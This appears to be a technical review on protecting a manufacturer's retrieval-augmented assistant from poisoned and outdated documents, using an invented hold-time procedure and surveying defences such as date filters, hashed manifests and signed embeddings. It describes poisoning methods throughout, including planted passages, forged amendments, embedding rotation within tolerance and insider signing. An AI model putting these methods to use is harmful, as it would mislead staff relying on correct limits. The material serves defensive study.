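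One planted passage was usually enough to cause the error. When five were planted, at least one of them produced the attacker's answer by itself in all 96 HotpotQA cases and in 91 of 92 Natural Questions cases. The researchers also tried planted texts meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine one. In the plant, such a text might be a false note that moves the intermediate into a product group for which a genuine procedure allows 72 hours. Only 7 of 311 attempts with the small Llama model depended on the combination, and none did with a 70-billion-parameter model.

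### Five old copies and one new revision

Several of these defences trust what most passages agree on. On the open web this makes some sense. Suppose five independent sources are each right 80% of the time. The chance that at least three are right is

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

so the majority is more reliable than any one source. If the five are copies of one document, the majority is right exactly when that document is, and the figure stays at 80%. If the document is revision 6 and the date is 10 April 2026, all five are wrong together.

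Old copies will often outnumber current ones. Revision 6 was in force for 25 months, long enough for people to quote it in training slides, validation summaries and deviation reports. On the day of Batch A's hold, revision 7 had been in force for less than two weeks. The number of passages that give 72 hours reflects how long that limit was in use, not whether it still applies.

Suppose the assistant retrieves six passages: revision 6, a training slide, a copy on a shared drive, a validation summary and a closed deviation report, all with 72 hours, and revision 7 with 48. None of the tests described above used this case, but the design of each defence suggests what would happen:

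| Defence | Effect on the six passages | Likely answer for Batch A |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from each passage and take the majority | Five answers of 72 hours and one of 48 | 60 hours is within the limit |
| Keep the largest group of similar passages | Drops revision 7 if its wording differs from the rest, and keeps it with the old copies if it does not | 72 hours, or a conflict for the model to resolve |
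| Look for unusual search scores | Probably none, because all six are about the same subject | A conflict for the model to resolve |
| Compare with the model's own knowledge | None, because the limit is private | A conflict for the model to resolve |
| Search again, leaving out passages already used | Leaves out revision 7, perhaps the only source for 48 hours | 72 hours if more old copies turn up, otherwise no answer |

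The last row shows a conflict between ShieldRAG and document control. ShieldRAG excludes passages it has already used so that a planted text cannot be used to confirm itself. But document control aims for one authoritative source for each requirement, so there may be no second source to confirm the correct limit.

Without any defence, a strong model that saw all six passages with their effective dates might still choose revision 7. Voting over separate answers removes this possibility, because the model never sees the two revisions together.

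Updating the plant's training material does not solve the problem. By the time someone investigates Batch B, there may be five passages with 48 hours and only the archived revision 6 with 72, so the majority would be wrong for that batch too.

Counting copies of the same document as one source would help. Zhao and colleagues do this in principle, treating coordinated pages with a common origin as a single piece of support. In the plant, the five passages with 72 hours all come from revision 6, so the count becomes one against one. This count is fairer, but only the dates in the register can break the tie.

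### Why a genuine old procedure passes

Content filters check text for repeated questions, instructions addressed to the model, unnatural wording, unusual embeddings or claims that contradict common knowledge. Revision 6 has none of these. Trained staff wrote it on the company's template, experts reviewed it, and an authorised person signed it.

Reading the text more carefully cannot fix this. The text of revision 6 was the same on 31 March 2026, when the 72-hour limit applied, as on 1 April, when it did not. A filter that checks only the text must give the same result on both days, so if it rejects revision 6 on 1 April, it would also have rejected it on 31 March, when the plant needed it. Other passages in the index may change the result by agreeing with revision 6 or contradicting it, but the previous example shows how unreliable that is.

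The altered revision 7 is just as hard to catch. Changing 48 to 72 makes its hold-time sentence identical to the one the company approved for revision 6, so nothing about it looks forged, and it matches all the old copies. Software can find the change by comparing the passage with the approved original, but that checks where the text came from and whether it has changed, rather than what it says.

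A stricter filter could even remove the right document. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both plant texts that describe an earlier value as outdated and give a new one, just as a genuine change notice does. A filter trained to detect that pattern might block the announcement of the 48-hour limit and let revision 6 through.

### From public questions to a company's own index

Most of the evidence comes from encyclopedia and web questions. Of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey, 35 used Natural Questions, 31 used HotpotQA and 28 used MS MARCO. In 108 papers, or 92%, the researchers reported that their method improved protection. Liu and colleagues put this down largely to gentle tests: researchers usually test their own defence, and in only 11 papers could the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies. (Papers on poisoning did better than the rest in testing against adaptive attackers.)

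The attack results probably carry over to a closed index better than the defence results do. Far fewer people can write to a company's collection than to a public one, which makes an attack less likely but no less effective once someone has write access. A private hold time is easier to attack than a public fact in at least one respect, because the model hasn't learned a correct answer that could compete with the planted one.

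Attacks may also succeed less often when there are more correct passages to retrieve. ToxicRAG succeeded for 86% to 91% of targets on Natural Questions, which had slightly more than one genuine passage per question, but for only 61% to 63% on MS MARCO, which had about 90. The datasets differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the number of passages caused the gap. But a hold-time limit that appears in only one current procedure is closer to the Natural Questions case.

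Defences that rely on the model's own knowledge are the least likely to carry over to a plant's documents. One of them, Astute RAG, performed best in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.2, reducing CorruptRAG's average success from 84% to 6%. But it works by comparing the retrieved passages with the model's existing knowledge, which does not include the plant's hold limit. Bin Munir and colleagues tried their own consistency check on 10 questions about events after the model's training, and it abstained on all 10. It removed no genuine passages by mistake, but it gave no protection either, and the other two checks had to remove all the planted texts.

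A plant can still use content filters on files from outside its document system, such as supplier manuals and contractors' reports, which the register may not cover. Crude planted text is most likely to arrive in these files, and a false alarm does little harm if a person reviews the file before it enters the index. Letting a filter automatically drop passages from the plant's own procedures is riskier, because it could remove the only passage that gives 48 hours.

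## Restricting retrieval to approved documents in force

The document register shows that revision 6 stopped applying after 31 March 2026, but the text of revision 6 does not. A company can use the register to decide which passages the search software may rank. This hard filter excludes the forged memo, which has no register entry, and revision 6 for any date when it did not apply. It cannot catch an altered copy of revision 7, because revision 7's register entry is genuine, so the company also needs hashes and signatures to detect changes to a file.

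### Three designs for the index

The simplest design is an index of current documents only. It is small and easy to explain to an inspector, and no software fault can make it return archived text. The assistant correctly finds revision 7 for Batch A, held on 10 April. It also returns the same passage for Batch B, held on 20 March, which misleads the investigator because revision 6 applied on that date and is in the archive, which the assistant cannot search.

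Lawyers have the same problem, because a court usually applies the law as it stood when the events happened. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, studied this problem using the French tax code, where the article that set the standard company tax at 33⅓% in 2018 now sets it at 25%. They asked 11 language models 209 questions about less familiar figures on past dates. When the software searched an index of current law, the models answered 2.7% correctly on average, no better than the 3.0% without any documents. When it selected the version in force on the date in question, they answered 98.3% correctly.

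The test's design largely guaranteed a low score, because the current text contained the right answer to only one of the questions. The score still fairly represents Batch B, where the current procedure also lacks the right answer, but it does not measure how often such questions come up.

An index of all revisions with a hard filter can handle both batches. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built one for German statutes in *Asking For An Old Friend*. Their software takes the date from the question, removes every version that was not valid then, and searches what remains. In one of their questions, a police officer orders a blood sample in March 2017 without asking a judge. That was unlawful at the time, but the law changed in August 2017 to allow it.

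On 113 questions of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a fully correct outcome 79% of the time with the filtered index, 64% with web search and 35% with neither. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 50%, 40% and 37%, so a model can still reason badly even when it has the right text. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter, but give no figure.

Ranking newer text higher is the weakest design, although it needs only a date on each document. It favours the wrong revision for Batch B, and even for current questions it left more than half of the answers poisoned in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. The result can also depend heavily on the weight given to recency. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, added a recency score to searches of 849,579 computer logon records. The newest relevant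 record never reached the top ten with the default weight but always did with a tuned one.

A score can also use validity dates instead of age, as in Xu's synthetic policy collection. The combined score cut outdated answers from 35% to 13%, but expired text stayed in the ranking. One part of the score is 0.05 for an expired passage, while for a valid one it starts at 1 and halves every 30 days. A valid passage more than about 130 days old therefore scores lower on this part than an expired one, and many procedures stay in force for years.

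| Design | Batch A | Batch B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current documents only | Revision 7, correct | Revision 7, wrong | Cannot answer for past dates |
| All revisions, hard filter | Revision 7, correct | Revision 6, correct | Depends on the dates in the register |
| All revisions, newer text preferred | Usually revision 7 | Usually revision 7, wrong | Old text can still reach the model |

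The hard filter is the best choice for investigations. An index of only current documents is reasonable for operators on shift, as long as the assistant declines to answer questions about other dates.

### A plain filter compared with a version graph

Some products offer more elaborate machinery for versioned documents. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, a paper they revised in November 2026, tested how much of it is necessary. They describe two ways in which ordinary search fails on such collections:

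- **Version conflation.** The search mixes passages from different versions. Asked about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library, it ranked the 2.0 page last of seven. The later pages described a setting that 2.0 did not have.
- **Untracked implicit change.** No document states the answer, because it lies in the difference between two versions. If revision 7 has no change history, "When did the hold limit fall to 48 hours?" is such a question.

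VersionRAG links each document to its versions in a graph and searches only the version the question asks about. It also has a change layer, a stored list of differences between neighbouring versions. The researchers tested it with four language models on two datasets. One has 869 questions on 882 versions of software documents, and the other has 547 questions on 355 versions of five amended UK laws. The ranges below cover the four models:

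| Method | Right answers, software | Right answers, law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 34% to 58% | 21% to 26% |
| Version graph without the change layer | 79% to 87% | 65% to 70% |
| Full VersionRAG | 84% to 94% | 68% to 75% |

Stuhlmann and colleagues then replaced the graph with a plain metadata filter, which searches only passages labelled with the right document and version. With the filter, the system answered 85.5% of the software questions correctly, compared with 86.1% for the graph without its change layer, a difference well within chance. A company can therefore get most of the benefit by labelling passages in an ordinary search database.

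They ran this comparison with only one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and only on software. The questions also tended to name a version, whereas an investigator has a date, and VersionRAG does not convert dates into versions. A plant can do that with its register. (Xu quotes 58% for ordinary search and 90% for VersionRAG, which are figures from an earlier version of the paper.)

Without the change layer, the same model's accuracy on questions about implicit changes fell from 86% to 59%, while its accuracy on ordinary content stayed at 95%. A plant can get much of the layer's benefit by requiring a change history in every revision.

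### Step 1: name the authoritative repository

The authoritative repository is the system whose copy counts when two copies differ. For procedures, this is normally the document management system that holds the signed revisions. Team sites and shared drives can hold outdated material, because nobody has to withdraw a training slide when a limit changes. Köllisch also warns that every connected database gives an intruder more room to move between systems. Excluding these sources leaves the assistant with less material, and some of what it loses is easier to read than the procedures.

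Xu's design admits all sources and gives each a starting trust score, such as 0.95 for an official database, 0.90 for a policy document and 0.30 for a chat message. That might suit general office questions, but the weakness for quality decisions, as with any score, is that a chat message that closely matches the question can still rank above a more trusted source.

One repository may not be enough if, for example, the laboratory keeps specifications in its own system. The company can then name one repository for each type of document. The signs of failure are a citation that opens a file outside the named repository or a document number that appears in two repositories.

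### Step 2: let only a release write to the index

Many systems fill the index with a crawler, a program that scans folders on a schedule and copies what it finds. A crawler is easy to set up and will pick up a file it missed on an earlier scan, but it also copies drafts and forged memos. A system can instead add text only when the repository sends a message that an authorised person has released a revision. This keeps out unapproved text, but if a message is lost, the index will lack a valid revision. Adding text on release is still the better choice because Step 6 can find a missing revision.

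The release event also prevents the error described earlier, in which rescanning revision 6 makes the 72-hour limit current again. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested MemStrata's rule, which treats the last statement to arrive as current, on 130 changes in software projects. The rule gave 98.5% correct answers, but accuracy fell to 10.8% after the system had read each old statement once more. The accuracy of sorting search results by time of arrival fell from 50.8% to 6.9%.

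A guard that blocked the return of retired values restored accuracy to 97.7%. But it would also block a justified return to 72 hours in revision 8. Yadav proves that no fixed rule can handle both cases if it uses only the values and their order, because a rescan and a real return both produce the sequence 72, 48, 72. The experiment used one small answering model and single runs, but the proof does not depend on either. A release event supplies the missing information, which is whether somebody approved the change.

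The event recording a change has to come from the repository itself. If the software accepted text inside a document, such as "this corrects revision 7", as proof of a change, anyone who could add a document could retire a limit.

Only the account that processes releases should have permission to write to the index. Administrators can have a button that rebuilds the index from the repository, but they should not be able to edit passages. This follows the rule of least privilege that Köllisch recommends, under which each account gets only the access it needs. If the index contains a passage without a matching release, or a change made from a personal account, the restriction has failed.

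### Step 3: label every passage

Every passage, not just the first, needs to be labelled with its document number, revision, status, effective date, end date, sites and products, because the hold limit and the cover page may be in different passages.

Software can read some of these details from the document. Stuhlmann and colleagues compared a simple program with a language model for extracting details such as the version number. The finished system scored 87.6% with the program and 86.9% with the language model. But revision 6 cannot contain its own end date, because nobody knew that date when they wrote the revision. The end date has to come from the register, and it makes sense to take the other fields from there too.

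The company can copy the fields onto each passage or look them up in the register for every question. Copies are fast and work with ordinary search databases, but they go out of date if someone corrects the register. A live lookup avoids this but makes the assistant unusable whenever the register is offline. Copying is adequate if every change to the register triggers an update of the copies. Blank fields and labels that differ from the signed cover page are signs of failure.

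### Step 4: filter before ranking

Let D be the date in question, s the site and m the product. The software may rank a passage p only if it meets all of these conditions:

> status(p) is "approved" or "superseded"
>
> effective(p) ≤ D ≤ end(p)
>
> s is in sites(p)
>
> m is in products(p)

The end date is the last day on which the revision applies. If there is none yet, the software treats it as later than any D. Both revisions in the example cover the site and product, so only the dates matter:

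| Revision | In force | Batch A, D = 10 April 2026 | Batch B, D = 20 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 March 2024 to 31 March 2026 | Removed | Ranked |
| 7 | From 1 April 2026 | Ranked | Removed |

A status condition that admits only "approved" documents will exclude revision 6 in May, when its status is "superseded", leaving no answer for Batch B. The filter also has to check each document's end date. Grofsky's filter for past dates removes only documents newer than the chosen date, so for Batch A it would leave both revisions in the ranking.

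Filtering after ranking is less work in some systems, but it can lose the right passage. Suppose the top five results for Batch A are revision 6 and four other passages from superseded documents, and revision 7 is sixth. Filtering those five leaves nothing. If the software filters before ranking, revision 7 moves to the top.

Another sound method is to find the document through any of its revisions and then substitute the revision in force. *Temporal Misgrounding* used this method, and for 99% of questions the five articles retrieved included the right version. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) also proposes searching for the provision first and then selecting the version by a fixed rule. The method helps when a question uses wording that only an old revision contains. But a section can move or disappear between revisions, so the software has to find the matching passage again.

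The filter also needs the right D. Prior and colleagues extracted it from the question with a text pattern, which is risky when the question contains two dates, as in "Batch B was held on 20 March and we are reviewing it on 4 May". A language model should not choose D either. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, nine models correctly identified which version of the law a provision came from in at least 88% of test questions, but usually picked the newer law for cases governed by the older one.

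A separate date field is safer. If the investigator opens the assistant from a deviation record, the software can fill in the event date, site and product. If the investigator types a question into an empty search box, today's date is a convenient default, but the answer should display it prominently. If the logs show many investigations of old batches with today's date in the field, people are accepting the default without thinking.

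### Step 5: switch revisions when the new one takes effect

With a date filter, the plant can load revision 7 when it is approved on 12 March and enter 31 March as the end date of revision 6. At midnight on 1 April, the filter starts admitting revision 7 for questions about that day, with no change to the index.

If an index holds only current documents, the software must replace the old revision when a new one takes effect. If it deletes revision 6 first, questions about the document go unanswered until revision 7 is ready. If it adds revision 7 first, the model may receive the limits from both revisions. The best solution is to prepare a second index in advance and switch to it in one operation.

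Plants sometimes postpone an effective date because training is late. If someone postpones revision 7 until 8 April but leaves the end date of revision 6 at 31 March, no revision is in force for a week. The software can prevent this by setting each revision's end date to the day before the next one takes effect. People then enter end dates only for procedures that the plant withdraws without a replacement. If there is an unexplained gap, or if two revisions are listed as in force on the same date for the same site and product, the dates are wrong.

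### Step 6: reconcile the index and the register

Messages get lost and deletions fail, so the company has to compare the index with the register regularly. A check in one direction finds only half of the errors:

| Comparison | What it finds | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the register to the index | Missing revisions | The release message for revision 7 never arrived | Load the revision and find the lost message |
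| From the index to the register | Passages with no valid entry | Someone added a memo directly to the index | Block the passage and investigate |
| Between matching entries | Labels that differ | Someone corrected an end date only in the register | Copy the fields again |

The check should count passages as well as documents. If revision 7 has 55 passages and the index holds only 54, comparing document numbers will not reveal the gap, and the missing passage may be the one with the hold limit.

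A nightly check takes few resources and limits how long an error can last. A check after every release finds mistakes sooner but misses changes between releases, so a plant with frequent revisions should do both. The software can block unknown passages automatically, because hiding a stray memo does little harm. A person should look into missing revisions and repeated differences. If the same passage returns every week after deletion, something other than the release process is still writing to the index.

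### Cases that need more than one pair of dates

The easiest exception to handle is a revision that the plant has approved but not yet put into effect. Cymbler and colleagues call using such a revision too early "future-law leakage", though they did not test for it. The date condition prevents this as long as D is today or earlier. Trainers still need revision 7 in March, and the plant can give them a separate view that shows the effective date with every passage.

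Partial amendments are harder to handle. de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, points out that a law amending another usually states only the new wording, so a reader has to combine several texts to learn what applied on a given day. Similarly, the change notice of 15 June, which suspends section 6.3 of revision 7 until vessel requalification is complete, has to be read together with that revision. If the plant indexes the notice as an ordinary document, both the notice and revision 7 pass the filter, but the search may still miss the notice.

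The cleanest remedy is to issue a complete new revision, but an urgent change may not allow time for this. The plant can instead record the notice against section 6.3 in the register and have the software remove that section while the notice applies. Letting a language model combine the texts is the worst option, because nobody has approved the result. Whichever method the plant uses, the retrieved set has to meet the two conditions given earlier for superseded documents.

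The notice is also a temporary change, which the simple rule doesn't handle well. If requalification finishes on 2 July, section 6.3 is in force from 1 April to 14 June and again from 3 July. The register needs a list of periods to record this, because one effective date and one end date are not enough. The last day of the notice is also unknown at first, so someone must be responsible for entering it, with a review date in case they forget.

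A hold can also start under one revision and end under the next. Suppose a batch waited 60 hours, from 8:00 on 30 March until 20:00 on 1 April. de Martim separates the date a text enters into force from the events it applies to, and only the second can settle this case. The plant therefore has to state in revision 7 whether the new limit covers holds that had already begun. Without such a rule, the assistant should return both revisions with their dates and leave the decision to the quality unit.

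Stuhlmann and colleagues note that filtering by another attribute, such as a software platform, needs only one more condition. Adding a condition for site works when each site has its own procedure. If a corporate procedure covers every site and one site has an approved exception, both documents will pass the filter for that site. The register then has to list the corporate procedure as not applying to that site or record that the exception takes priority. The filter should take the site from the batch record, because an investigator at headquarters may be reviewing a batch made elsewhere.

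Translations often arrive late. On 1 April, the plant may have revision 7 in English but only revision 6 in German. A filter that selects by language first would return the old German text if its end date were missing. Each translation should therefore inherit the dates of the revision it translates, and the software should select the revision first and the language second, as in *Deterministic Legal Agents*. If revision 7 has no German translation, the software can show the English text with a warning. Some plants may prefer to delay the effective date until every translation is ready, which is safer but keeps the old limit in use longer.

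External standards are not released through the plant's own system, and an old edition can stay in use after a new one appears, as with ISO 9001. The register has to record which edition the company follows, from what date and for what purpose, and someone has to watch for new editions. If the licence does not allow the company to copy the full text into an index, the assistant can still give the edition and its location.

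### Missing labels and wrong dates

A hard filter can hide a valid document. If revision 7 has no site in its label, it fails the site condition and the assistant finds no hold limit. Allowing blank fields would avoid this, but a planted memo with blank fields would also pass. For quality decisions, it is better to exclude passages with blank fields, tell the user the assistant found no applicable document, and send the question to document control. Frequent empty answers are still a safety problem because people will go back to the copy on the shared drive.

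*NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) measured the trade-off in a collection where software had to infer validity dates from Wikipedia text. For questions about changing facts, ordinary search found 50% of the relevant facts in its top 20 results. Filtering by the inferred dates reduced this to 34%, but raised the share of valid facts among those the answers covered from 84% to 93%. The paper nevertheless describes the filter as causing no loss. Two cruder methods, admitting only documents published within 180 days of the date in question and indexing the latest versions, found almost nothing. Dates from a register should be far more complete than inferred ones, so a plant can expect a smaller loss.

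Removing a passage also removes the evidence that something has changed. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes FR-Bank, a memory store for AI assistants that hides inactive records by default. It reports that FR-Bank's published evaluation found a pass rate of only 5% on questions about retracted information. An assistant with such a store may not learn that a user has cancelled a trip. In the plant, a supervisor who remembers the 72-hour limit would get the new limit without being told that the old one no longer applied.

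Giving the model the old text to explain this would bring back part of the original problem. When Yadav added each retired value to the prompt beside the current one, accuracy on current questions fell from 95% to 85%. Mullick and Tüzün found that a summary of record counts and topic names, without the stored values, was often enough for models to recognise that withdrawn content mattered. The plant can similarly print "Revision 6 ended on 31 March 2026" beside the answer and leave out the 72-hour limit.

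The other drawback is that an error in the register affects every answer that depends on it. If someone gives revision 6 an end date of 30 April, the overlap with revision 7 will reveal the mistake. But if the same person also enters 1 May as the effective date of revision 7, the dates will be consistent and reconciliation won't catch the mistake. Everyone who asks about Batch A will then get 72 hours as the answer. A second person should therefore compare each new entry with the signed document before the filter uses the entry.

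When the plant corrects such an entry, it should keep the old dates and record when they changed. For laws, de Martim similarly distinguishes the date a rule applies from the date the official system recorded it. Suppose a supervisor cleared Batch A on 15 April and someone corrected the register on 10 May. A reviewer would need the corrected entry to see that 48 hours was the right limit, and the earlier entry to see why the assistant answered 72.

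## Recording and verifying where each passage came from

The register can direct the software to revision 7 for Batch A, but it cannot show whether someone has changed 48 to 72 in that revision's stored text. For that, the company needs provenance, a verifiable record of where a passage came from, who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page of security guidance for AI systems, lists hashes, digital signatures and certificates among the ways to check a document's authenticity and integrity.

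### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and it changes if any character of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash is only useful if the value it is compared with can be trusted. Someone who can edit both the file and the list of hashes can change the file and update its hash to match. The company therefore uses a private key to digitally sign the list of approved files and their hashes. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature on this signed list, which is called a manifest.

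*Caleta* (2026), which describes a system for running language models locally, applies a check to model files that works equally well for procedures. The software proceeds only if

length(file) = declared length, and SHA-256(file) = declared hash

The paper notes two gaps in the check. Someone could replace the file after the check but before the software opens it. A plant can close this gap by reading the file once and using that copy for both the hash and the text. The manifest may also contain false information, which no calculation can fix.

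An old manifest also keeps its valid signature. If someone restores the manifest from February 2026, the software will accept it and find no revision 7. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes signed update packages that prevent this with version numbers that can only rise. One key is enough to add text to these packages, but changing existing text requires signatures from several editors. A plant could similarly require two people to sign any manifest that replaces or withdraws a procedure.

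### The hold-time passage from approval to prompt

In the invented plant, the passage with the 48-hour limit goes through five steps:

1. **Approval.** On 12 March 2026 the approvers sign the file of revision 7, and the document management system computes its hash.
2. **Manifest.** The release service adds an entry with the document number, revision, file length, hash, approvers and effective date, and signs the new manifest.
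3. **Ingestion.** The indexing software checks the manifest's signature and recomputes the hash of the file it received. If the hashes differ, it stops.
4. **Passages.** The software cuts the text into 55 passages. For the hold-time passage it records the file's hash, the revision, the location (section 6.3, page 9), and a hash of the passage's exact text and labels. It then signs the list of all 55.
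5. **Retrieval.** When a supervisor asks about Batch A, the software recomputes the passage's hash before putting the passage in the prompt. If the hash is not on the signed list, the software withholds the passage and alerts document control.

The passage needs its own hash because the file's hash covers the formatted document, not the text that software extracted from it. If the software misreads 48 as 43, the passage hash will be computed from the wrong number and won't reveal the error. Before signing the list, the plant should therefore have a person or a second extraction program compare every number in the passages with the approved pages.

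The hash has to cover the stored text before the software formats it for the prompt. Otherwise an extra space added in formatting will set off an alarm, and staff will learn to ignore alarms. The hash should also cover labels such as the effective date and the site. It has to leave out the end date, because the register supplies that later.

### A digit altered before approval, after approval and in the index

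| Where 48 becomes 72 | What the checks find | Result for Batch A |
|---|---|---|
| The draft, before approval | Nothing, because the approvers sign the altered text | 72 hours |
| The approved file, before ingestion | The file's hash differs from the manifest | No answer until someone restores the file |
| The approved file, after ingestion | The next check of stored files fails, but the indexed passage is intact | 48 hours, with a link to a page that gives 72 |
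| The indexed passage | The passage's hash is not on the signed list | No answer, and an alert |

The last row depends on who can use the key that signs the passage list. An index administrator with access to that key can change the limit and sign the list again, so the plant should keep the key out of administrators' reach. The plant can also periodically rebuild the passages from the approved files and compare the hashes, which would reveal the change even if someone had misused the key.

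An altered draft passes every check because the checks show only that the text came from a particular file, that the holder of a particular key signed for it, and that nobody has changed it since. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) tested four packages, each containing a report and its evidence, and the hashes matched the manifests. They take this as proof that the contents agree with the manifest, but not as proof of who approved the contents or whether the facts are right.

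Provenance also doesn't show that a document currently applies. Revision 6 still has a matching hash and valid signatures, so only the date filter excludes it for Batch A. Nor does provenance show whether 48 hours is short enough to keep bacteria from growing, which has to be checked in the plant's validation data. An assistant that prints "verified" beside a passage therefore overstates what has been checked, and "Text matches approved revision 7" is more accurate.

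### Embeddings that do not match their text

Someone can also change how a passage ranks by altering its embedding and leaving its text alone. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) reports that there was no established method for verifying where stored embeddings came from, and proposes signing each embedding together with its source text. Signing makes later changes detectable, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that a dishonest signer can attach a false embedding to harmless text from the start.

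The obvious check is to recompute the embedding and compare. The results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on how many texts they process at once. A checker may therefore accept any stored embedding whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least some threshold τ. This lets an attacker turn the embedding by an angle of up to arccos τ. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis show that the attacker can push the right passage out of first place whenever

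m < arccos τ

where m is the angle between the question and its closest competitor minus the angle between the question and the right passage.

In the two-number example used earlier, revision 7 is 15.3 degrees from the question and revision 6 is 16.3 degrees away, so m is about 1 degree. Even a threshold of 0.999 allows a turn of 2.6 degrees, which is enough to put revision 6 first. The date filter would still exclude revision 6 for Batch A, but an attacker could promote another passage that is in force.

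Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these margins in five document collections. Even a tolerance as small as rounding error left up to 5.5% of questions exposed, mostly because of exact duplicates. A tolerance loose enough to cover the difference between a full-precision and a compressed embedding model left 98% to 100% exposed. On a small computer running a local language model, an attack within that tolerance cut correct answers from 75% to 39%.

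They note that being outranked by a near-duplicate may do no harm. In document control it often would, because the near-duplicate may be an earlier revision with a different limit. The plant can avoid the problem of tolerances by computing its own embeddings from verified text and overwriting the stored ones. This matters most when a supplier delivers a ready-made index.

### A hash manifest tested on building regulations

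*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a November 2026 master's thesis by Yingyan He, contains the most detailed test of a manifest. LightRAG is open-source RAG software that searches passages and builds a graph. To build the graph, a language model lists the things each passage mentions and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. The prompt then contains both passages and descriptions.

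The collection consisted of two UK government volumes: the merged Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting the building regulations, and a manual to the regulations. LightRAG turned them into 850 passages, 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The test had 150 questions, mostly about values such as the minimum width of an escape stair. An attack succeeded only if the answer left out the correct value, gave the attacker's value and was not a refusal. Yingyan He tried four attacks:

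- **False passages** repeated the question and stated an altered value. With five per question, they succeeded on 33 of 150 questions, and the correct value was missing from about six in ten answers.
- **False relations** made conflicting claims about where a rule applied, using a term that also appeared in another part of the regulations. They succeeded on 22 of 150.
- **False amendments** announced a new value. The system repeated all three, as mentioned earlier, but the strict count recorded no successes, because the answers still mentioned the real value and described it as superseded.
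- **Attacks adapted to the defences** did no better than the false relations they were compared with.

The defence had three parts. A retrieval filter favoured passages from files whose names and hashes were in a manifest, and also considered similarity and signs of unusual text. A graph check removed relations that contradicted a table of 145 official values. An answer check used another model to test whether the cited evidence supported each sentence, and withheld the answer if it did not. The table shows results for 72 questions targeted with false relations, each asked three times:

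| Defence | Attack succeeded | Refused to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% |
| Manifest filter | 2% | 0% | 86% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% |

The complete defence stopped every attack mainly by refusing to answer, so its 0% attack success rate is a much weaker result than the manifest filter's 2%. On unattacked questions, accuracy was 92% with the manifest filter and 90% without it. Every combination that included the answer check lowered accuracy on these questions by 58 to 74 percentage points.

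One variant of the filter, which used a different method to detect unusual text, lost 32 points on a clean index. The manifest cannot have caused the loss, because it gave every genuine passage the same score. This is a good reason for a plant to use the manifest alone, as a yes-or-no test.

In one run with all defences on, the search found about 55 false passages per targeted question, but the manifest blocked them all. None of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

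With only the manifest filter on, the attacker still succeeded in 5 of 216 answers, none of which cited a planted passage. Yingyan He captured the full prompts for two questions of this kind from a later run, three times each. Each time, the false claim was in the graph descriptions and not in the passages. LightRAG had written those descriptions while indexing the planted documents. It merged text from several sources without recording which documents the text came from, so the filter had nothing to check the descriptions against.

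The thesis covers one system and one answering model. Its author both wrote the questions and analysed the results, although the main tests were registered in advance. The exact rates may not apply to a plant's index, but the leak probably affects any system that writes summaries or descriptions before it checks the source.

Revisions make this worse. If the software merges the hold-time statements of revisions 6 and 7 into one description, that description belongs to neither revision, so filtering by date does not work on it. For quality decisions, the simplest solution is to give the model only passages from the procedures. A plant that wants summaries should check the manifest before any software reads the document, and write a separate summary for each revision.

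In *PRISMA*, Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter separation for medicines information. Their system stores official documents unchanged and keeps interpretations separately. People review each interpretation, which has a version number and a link to its source. The collection had more than 16,000 documents but only 38 sets of reviewed statements, covering five medicines. Human review on this scale would suit a short list of critical limits better than a whole library of procedures.

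### Genuine amendments that are not yet in the manifest

The filter removed the planted documents because they were missing from the manifest. It did not check whether their contents were false. Yingyan He points out that it would also remove a genuine new amendment missing from the manifest, and measured the effect by adding a real 2026 amendment to the index and testing the system on 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 of the 20 correctly without the amendment, 17 when the amendment was indexed but missing from the manifest, and 16 when it was also in the manifest.

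The same leak explains why the filter appeared to do no harm. The filter withheld the amendment's passages as designed, but their wording still reached the model through the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where it could be traced. If the plant fixes the leak, genuine documents missing from the manifest will no longer reach the model.

Someone therefore has to decide which new documents are genuine before the software indexes them. The formal release step settles this for a plant's own procedures, but supplier specifications and external standards are harder to verify. Before adding one to the manifest, a named person should confirm it with the supplier or publisher, using a known contact and not contact details in the document.

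Urgent changes also need a fast route into the manifest. Until the plant adds the 15 June notice suspending section 6.3, the assistant will keep returning the 48-hour limit with a valid signature. It is safer to have someone on call who can sign a release, and to block section 6.3 until the notice is added, than to accept unsigned notices, which would avoid the delay but also let in forged ones.

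### When an insider changes the number before signing

A manifest gives no protection against a dishonest person with authority to sign. Patil (2026) proves this in *RAGShield*. An insider changes a number and signs the altered document with a valid key, and a check that looks only at signatures accepts it, so the attack succeeds exactly as often as it would with no check. In the plant, an author could change 48 to 72 after the last review, and honest approvers could sign without noticing.

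Comparing embeddings would not reveal the change, because the original and altered texts have nearly identical embeddings, as revisions 6 and 7 do. Patil's altered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 to the originals.

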